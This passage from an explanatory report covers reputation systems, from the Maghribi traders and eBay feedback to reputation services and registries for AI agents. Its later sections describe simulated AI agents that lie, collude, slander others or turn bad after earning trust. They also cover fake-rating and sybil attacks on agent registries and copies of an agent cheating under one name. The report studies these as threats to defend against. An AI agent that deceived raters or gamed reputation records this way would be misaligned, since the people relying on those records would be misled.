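Merchants face a similar problem when they entrust goods to people they can't watch. In the eleventh century, a group of Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders did business across the Islamic Mediterranean through agents in distant ports, who could easily have kept some of the proceeds. Greif (1993), in *Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade*, argued that the traders prevented this by forming a coalition whose members shared news about agents and refused to hire any agent who had cheated one of them.

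An example with made-up numbers shows why sharing news of a theft matters. Suppose an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 per season earns 10 more per season from a merchant than from other work, but could steal 40. If only the victim hears of the theft and the agent finds another merchant after one season, stealing costs the agent 9. If every merchant hears of it and refuses to hire the agent again, it costs 90. To keep agents honest, a merchant would have to pay them about 44 more per season than other work does if news isn't shared, but only about 4.4 more if it is.

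Merchants also have a selfish reason to join the boycott. An agent whom nobody else will hire has less to lose by cheating again, so a merchant would have to pay that agent more than one with a good reputation to ensure honesty. The boycott therefore avoids the second-order free-rider problem described earlier.

Historians disagree about whether the traders worked this way. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, argue that none of the evidence shows that a coalition existed. In their account, the traders used the courts to enforce agreements with agents, and some also belonged to a network of trusted associates that was not exclusive and had no clear membership.

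Greif replied in *Contract Enforcement and Institutions among the Maghribi Traders* (2008) that the courts played only a marginal role in these disputes. A longer reply, *The Maghribi traders* (2012), accuses Edwards and Ogilvie of overstating their evidence, for instance by citing one legal case 13 times in 16 footnotes. By Greif's count, the surviving documents cover thousands of relationships between merchants and agents, but fewer than six court documents may concern disputes between merchants and their agents. About three-quarters of the relationships did not rest on a legal contract.

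The threat of a lawsuit can keep agents honest without anyone going to court, so the small number of lawsuits doesn't settle the matter. The lack of contracts is better evidence for Greif, since an agent without one probably had less to fear from a judge. Bernstein, in *Revisiting the Maghribi Traders (again)*, thinks the critics' facts are compatible with Greif's main idea if the traders formed a network of linked clusters. Both sides accept that reputation mattered, but they disagree about how organized the boycott was and how much the law supported it.

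### A judge who keeps the records

News travels well among people who write to each other regularly, but traders in a large community can't keep track of everyone. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, showed that they don't have to if a judge keeps records for them. Their model takes its inspiration from the law merchant, the commercial law of medieval Europe. The judge has no power to seize goods or make anyone pay:

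1. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge a small fee to find out whether the other has failed to pay any past judgment.
2. The two then trade, and each can be honest or cheat.
3. A trader who has been to the judge beforehand can complain about being cheated, which also costs something.
4. If the complainant was honest and the other trader cheated, the judge awards damages.
5. The cheat can pay or refuse. The judge records any refusal, and other traders then stop dealing honestly with that person.

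Suppose cheating brings a trader an extra 10, damages are 20, and each future deal is worth 4 after the fee. With a discount factor of 0.9, future trade is worth 36. A trader who cheats and pays the damages ends up 10 worse off. Refusing to pay saves 20 but loses future trade worth 36, so the trader is better off paying. The system therefore works if damages are between 10 and 36 and complaining costs less than the victim can recover. Traders have a reason to pay the judge's fee because if they didn't, they couldn't complain and their partners could cheat them freely.

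Each trader needs to know only whether a partner has unpaid judgments, and the judge has to remember only those judgments. The judge considers what both traders did, whereas image scoring is based on only one side's actions. A trader who cheats can clear their record by paying the judgment.

The historical evidence for the model is weaker than its logic. The title of Milgrom, North, and Weingast's paper refers to the Champagne fairs, a center of European trade in the thirteenth century. But Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, find that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts there. *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast*, a review of the model on Truth on the Market, adds that some researchers doubt whether the law merchant ever existed as a legal code.

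### Reputation as one safeguard among several

None of these cases isolates the effect of reputation. Valencia's farmers cared about their good name, but they also had guards, a court and a fixed order for taking water. The Maghribi traders shared news about agents but could also take disputes to court. To measure what reputation adds, researchers would have to compare communities that have the same boundaries, rules and penalties but differ in whether they publicize offenses.

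These cases suggest that reputation records need clear rules and a way to dispute unfair scores. Villagers in Törbel could easily recognize over-grazing because they had agreed on a quota, and people in the Japanese villages knew when the forest was closed. Agents in Harvest have a fixed group and a fixed orchard, but no quota, closed season or way to dispute an unfair score. A simple limit on picking when apples are scarce might make their reputation scores much more useful.

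## Online ratings, false reports and new identities

Buyers on eBay usually deal with strangers, unlike Valencia's irrigators, who knew their neighbors, or the Maghribi traders, who often wrote to each other. They pay before the seller ships and depend on earlier buyers' published feedback, which makes the site a large natural test of reputation systems.

### What a good record is worth

After each sale, eBay let the buyer and seller give each other a positive, neutral or negative rating. Next to each item for sale, it showed the number of users who had rated the seller positively minus the number who had rated them negatively.

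Sellers with high scores tend to get higher prices, but they may also write better descriptions or sell better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, separated these effects by having one dealer sell under several names. The dealer, who had a score above 2,000, prepared matched pairs of vintage postcard lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under the established name and the other under one of seven new names.

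Across 198 pairs, the dealer sold 63 percent of the lots listed under the established name and 56 percent of those listed under new names. Buyers were willing to pay about 8.1 percent more under the established name, or $1.23 on a typical $15 lot. This estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from slightly below zero to about 19 percent. The established name also attracted more former customers, so some of the premium may have come from their own experience with the dealer.

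In a smaller experiment, Resnick and colleagues gave some new sellers one or two negative ratings and compared them with new sellers that had none. Over 35 pairs of lots, buyers did not clearly prefer the sellers with clean records. The researchers suspect that most buyers looked only at the overall score, which barely differed between the two groups, and never clicked through to the complaints.

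### Retaliation and inflated ratings

Sellers on eBay received negative ratings only about 1 percent of the time, but many unhappy buyers had reason to stay silent. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013), in *Engineering Trust*, examined how two-way ratings distort a record. Each rating appeared as soon as a user submitted it, so a seller could wait for the buyer's rating and then match it. When both sides left a rating that was neutral, negative or later withdrawn, the seller's came second more than 85 percent of the time. Sellers typically returned a negative rating within a day, but took about three days to return a positive one.

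Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21 percent of purchases. Reciprocity encouraged buyers to report good transactions, because sellers promised them a positive rating in return. A redesign that stopped retaliation could also remove this incentive and leave the site with fewer ratings.

An experiment tested two redesigns in a laboratory market with 192 students. Three buyers bid for an item, and the seller then chose its quality, from 0 to 100 percent. Suppose an item is worth 200 to the winner at full quality, costs the seller 100 to provide and sells for 150. If the seller delivers full quality, the seller and the buyer each gain 50. If the seller delivers nothing, the seller gains 150 and the buyer loses 150.

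In the first version of the market, the students used eBay's existing rules. In the second, neither side could see the other's rating before submitting its own. In the third, the existing ratings remained, but buyers could add a detailed rating that sellers could not answer.

| | eBay's existing rules | Blind ratings | Added one-sided rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who left a rating | About 80% | 68% | 77% |
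| Sellers who left a rating | About 60% | 34% | 57% |
| Gain in market efficiency | – | 16% | 27% |

Under the existing rules, the market achieved only 47 percent of the possible gains from trade. The two redesigns, blind ratings and a one-sided rating, both made buyers more critical of mediocre quality, but only the one-sided rating clearly improved efficiency. The gain from blind ratings could have been due to chance, partly because each version had only eight independent groups.

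eBay added one-sided ratings in 2007. The following year, it stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) found that sellers with poor ratings before that change tended to get better ones afterward, though still not as good as other sellers'.

Rules for withdrawing ratings can also encourage retaliation. If both sides must agree to a withdrawal, a seller can respond to a buyer's negative rating with one of its own, then offer to withdraw both. *Fixing Feedback Revision Rules in Online Markets* (Bolton, Breuer and colleagues) reports an experiment in which letting each side withdraw its own rating without the other's consent reduced this bargaining and increased cooperation.

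Ratings can become less informative even when nobody retaliates. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022) found that ratings had become substantially more positive over time in five online marketplaces. They attribute this partly to raters who don't want to harm a seller. If most sellers get five stars, a seller can lose business over a four-star rating, so considerate buyers give five as well. This raises the average further and makes four stars look even worse.

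*Reputation in the Long-Run*, an earlier version of the study by Filippas and Horton, attributed at least 35 to 45 percent of the increase in one marketplace's scores to lower standards. Raters there were candid when their feedback was private, but scores began to inflate once it became public.

Inflated ratings can still be useful. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024) fitted a model to eBay data in *Learning from Online Ratings* and found that, after 25 transactions, buyers in the model could identify a seller's type correctly more than 95 percent of the time. An honest newcomer, however, has to make those 25 sales before buyers can identify its type that reliably.

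### Starting again under a new name

The sellers in these studies kept their names, but a seller with a bad record can often open a new account. If buyers treat new accounts well, a seller can keep cheating and opening new accounts without being penalized.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem in a prisoner's dilemma equivalent to a donation game with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1. Players meet at random, see each other's records and can change names for free. Newcomers have to help established players, who sometimes refuse to help them in return.

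Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round and newcomers replace them, so a player stays for ten rounds on average. Let *q* be the probability that established players refuse to help a newcomer. (A public random signal tells everyone when to refuse, so nobody mistakes a justified refusal for cheating.) An established player who considers cheating and returning under a new name faces the following trade-off:

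1. Cheating saves the cost of helping, which is 1.
2. The player stays for another round with probability 0.9. As a newcomer, the player then meets an established partner 90 percent of the time and misses out on help worth 2 with probability *q*. This costs 1.8*q* on average.
3. A player who had kept the old name could instead have met a newcomer 10 percent of the time and saved 1 by refusing to help. Giving this up costs another 0.1*q*.
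4. The expected loss is 0.9 × (1.8*q* + 0.1*q*) = 1.71*q*, which is more than 1 only if *q* is above about 0.58.

Established players therefore have to turn newcomers away almost 60 percent of the time. An honest newcomer earns slightly less than zero points on average in the first round, instead of 1. The newcomer later recovers about half of this loss by collecting dues from others, but still ends up about 0.5 points short of the 10 that full cooperation would have brought.

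Mistreating newcomers only after a round in which somebody cheated would rarely spare them, because in a large population with occasional mistakes, somebody appears to cheat in almost every round. Friedman and Resnick proved that under these conditions no equilibrium does much better than paying dues. *The evolution of cooperation under cheap pseudonyms* reaches a similar conclusion with an evolutionary model, in which discriminators can defeat players who keep changing names only if the discriminators rarely cooperate with strangers.

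A designer could charge an entry fee instead, but the same fee burdens some players more than others. Suppose any given fee bothers a rich player only a hundredth as much as a poor one. In the example above, the fee would have to be about 111 to stop the rich player from cheating and then paying again to return under a new identity. A poor player would not pay that much to join a game worth only 10.

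Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single permanent pseudonym for each community. An intermediary checks who the person is and uses encryption to certify the pseudonym without learning it. Newcomers with such a pseudonym no longer have to accept poor treatment from established members. But they must prove who they are, and anyone with an unfairly bad record cannot escape it.

### False identities, false reports and betrayal

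*Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) lists name changes as one of five common attacks on reputation systems. The other four also have defenses that disadvantage honest newcomers.

| Attack | Possible defense | Cost to honest newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| One person runs many identities | Ignore raters with no link to people the user already trusts | Newcomers without such links get no rating |
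| A group praises its own members | Require proof of a transaction and limit each rater's influence | Praise from a few early customers counts for little |
| Rivals make false accusations | Wait for several independent reports | A newcomer's genuine complaint may have no effect |
| Someone builds a good name, then betrays people | Limit how much others can lose, and give old ratings less weight | Newcomers get only small jobs at first |

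In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested a defense against false identities using 66 million payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million in total. Their ratings follow chains of payments from providers a buyer already trusts. Suppose Ana has paid provider P, and Ben has paid both P and provider Q. Ben's payments connect Ana to Q. A thousand fake customers who pay only Q do not improve its rating for Ana, because they have no connection to P. They would have to pay P to create one.

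In simulated attacks involving 813 buyers, manipulating ratings cost 20 percent of what those buyers had spent in total. Ramji and colleagues estimate that their ratings are about 23 times as hard to manipulate as those from a standard method based on similarities between customers.

False identities can do more damage to a shared resource than to a marketplace. If each fisher on the lake may take 10 tons a month, someone who registers under five names can take 50 tons without exceeding the quota under any of them. Limiting each boat's catch would help, but only if the fisher can't also hide who owns the boats.

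False accusations can also be more tempting. If four fishers get the fifth expelled from the lake, each can take 12.5 tons a month instead of 10, whether or not the fifth did anything wrong. A designer therefore can't count on the honest reports that Wu and Silva assumed in Harvest.

A seller can also gain more from a single fraud than a good reputation is worth. At the eBay premium of $1.23 a lot, a seller who expects to sell 1,000 more typical lots would lose about $1,230 in premiums by starting over, ignoring any lost sales. That is enough to deter cheating on a $15 purchase but not on a $5,000 one. A platform can hold large payments until the goods arrive, or allow only small sales until a seller has a longer record, but both measures also delay honest newcomers.

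### Cairn and the need for honest raters

Deployed AI agents increasingly have to choose tools and other agents they have never used. Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, built Cairn, a service where agents can look up ratings before using something and add their own afterward. Ratings run from 0 to 1, and an unrated agent starts at 0.5 with zero confidence. Cairn calculates the score in three steps:

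1. It adds up the good and bad evidence, each of which loses half its weight every three days.
2. It calculates the average rating as (1 + good evidence)/(2 + all evidence).
3. It gives this average a weight of *n*/(*n* + 3), where *n* is the total evidence, and gives the rest of the weight to 0.5.

One rating of 0 lowers a new agent's score only from 0.5 to about 0.46, which limits the harm from a false accusation. But an honest newcomer needs nine perfect ratings in quick succession to get above 0.8. Cairn also doesn't recommend agents whose confidence, *n*/(*n* + 3), is below 0.3, so one good rating is not enough to earn a recommendation.

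Fading helps Cairn detect an agent that builds a good reputation and then starts behaving badly. If an agent does ten jobs a day perfectly for a long time and then fails every job, its score drops to 0.5 after about three days. If ratings never faded, 100 days of perfect work would keep its score above 0.5 for another 100 days. The disadvantage is that an honest agent with 20 recent perfect ratings would fall below the recommendation threshold after about 12 days without work.

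Chard and colleagues simulated agents that lied, colluded, slandered others or behaved well before turning bad. Cairn detected 95 percent of the agents that turned bad within the simulated period. It also handled collusion and slander well when most raters were honest, but failed abruptly once dishonest raters approached a majority.

That is a majority of accounts, not of people. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes research on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, that could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents per owner. If one person can run that many raters, a few people could outnumber the honest raters. Cairn requires a key to submit ratings, but this helps only if people can't easily get many keys.

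Being too cautious also caused problems. When the simulated agents chose partners at random, Cairn identified persistent liars perfectly. When they dealt only with agents that already had good scores and enough evidence, it identified hardly any, because nobody dealt with the unrated agents to find out which ones lied. Some agents therefore have to take a chance on newcomers, even though each would rather leave that risk to others.

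In a field study on Moltbook, a language model rated 14,966 comments by 5,000 agents. Its ratings were unrelated to the site's popularity scores. A second model largely agreed with the first on a sample of comments, but the two could share biases, so the study doesn't establish which agents were trustworthy.

### A public registry for AI agents

ERC-8004 is a technical standard for recording the identities and reputations of AI agents on a blockchain, a shared public ledger. It launched on the Ethereum blockchain in January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe its three parts:

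- The Identity Registry gives each agent a transferable token, linked to a file that describes the agent and its services.
- The Reputation Registry lets any account rate an agent, except accounts registered as its owner or operator.
- The Validation Registry is meant to store independent checks of an agent's work, but it was not yet operating on the blockchains in the study.

Xiong and colleagues examined all activity on three blockchains up to May 13, 2026.

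| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a listed service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Typical cost of pushing a score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as probably coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

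The researchers flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded by the same source. This evidence is circumstantial because one source can fund unrelated people. Even if many of those reviewers were independent, the lack of evidence of real transactions is a serious problem.

The registry's simple average is also easy to manipulate because ratings have almost no upper or lower limit. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, yet a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero. The standard warns against averaging ratings from all accounts and leaves users to choose reliable reviewers. According to Xiong and colleagues, the services meant to help them do this did not yet exist.

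Recommended defenses against false praise include using median ratings, limiting each reviewer's influence, grouping accounts that share a funding source, and tying ratings to real payments or tasks. These changes would make false praise more expensive, but a new agent would need paying customers before it could earn a rating, and customers might want to see ratings first.

### When the name no longer fits the agent

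An accurate record of an agent's behavior can become outdated, because the agent's owner can replace its model, change its instructions or sell its identity without changing its name. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes that an agent's identity include its operator, its model or software version, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behavior.

A designer then has to decide what happens to the record after an update. If the record carries over, an owner can build a good reputation with a careful agent and then replace it with a reckless one. If every update resets the record, honest owners are distrusted like newcomers each time they fix a bug. A compromise would be to keep the owner's record but lower the confidence in the agent's score until the new version has been tested.

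Cheating can also become profitable when copies of an agent share one name. Suppose a good name is worth 90 in future business and cheating a customer brings in 10. A single agent would lose by cheating once, but if ten copies all cheat before anyone can update the record, their owner gains 100 and loses only 90. Giving each copy its own record would prevent this, but every copy would then start as a newcomer. Limiting the total value of unfinished work under one name would let copies share a record more safely.

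Newcomers might need less of a track record if they could prove important facts about themselves. The Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure (CCTI), which announced its launch in November 2026, is developing such proofs for AI agents. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* gives the example of a supplier whose agent proves claims about production and finances without revealing confidential records. In a shared fishery, similar proofs might let the skipper of a new boat show how much it had caught without revealing where, although they would not show how much it would catch next month.
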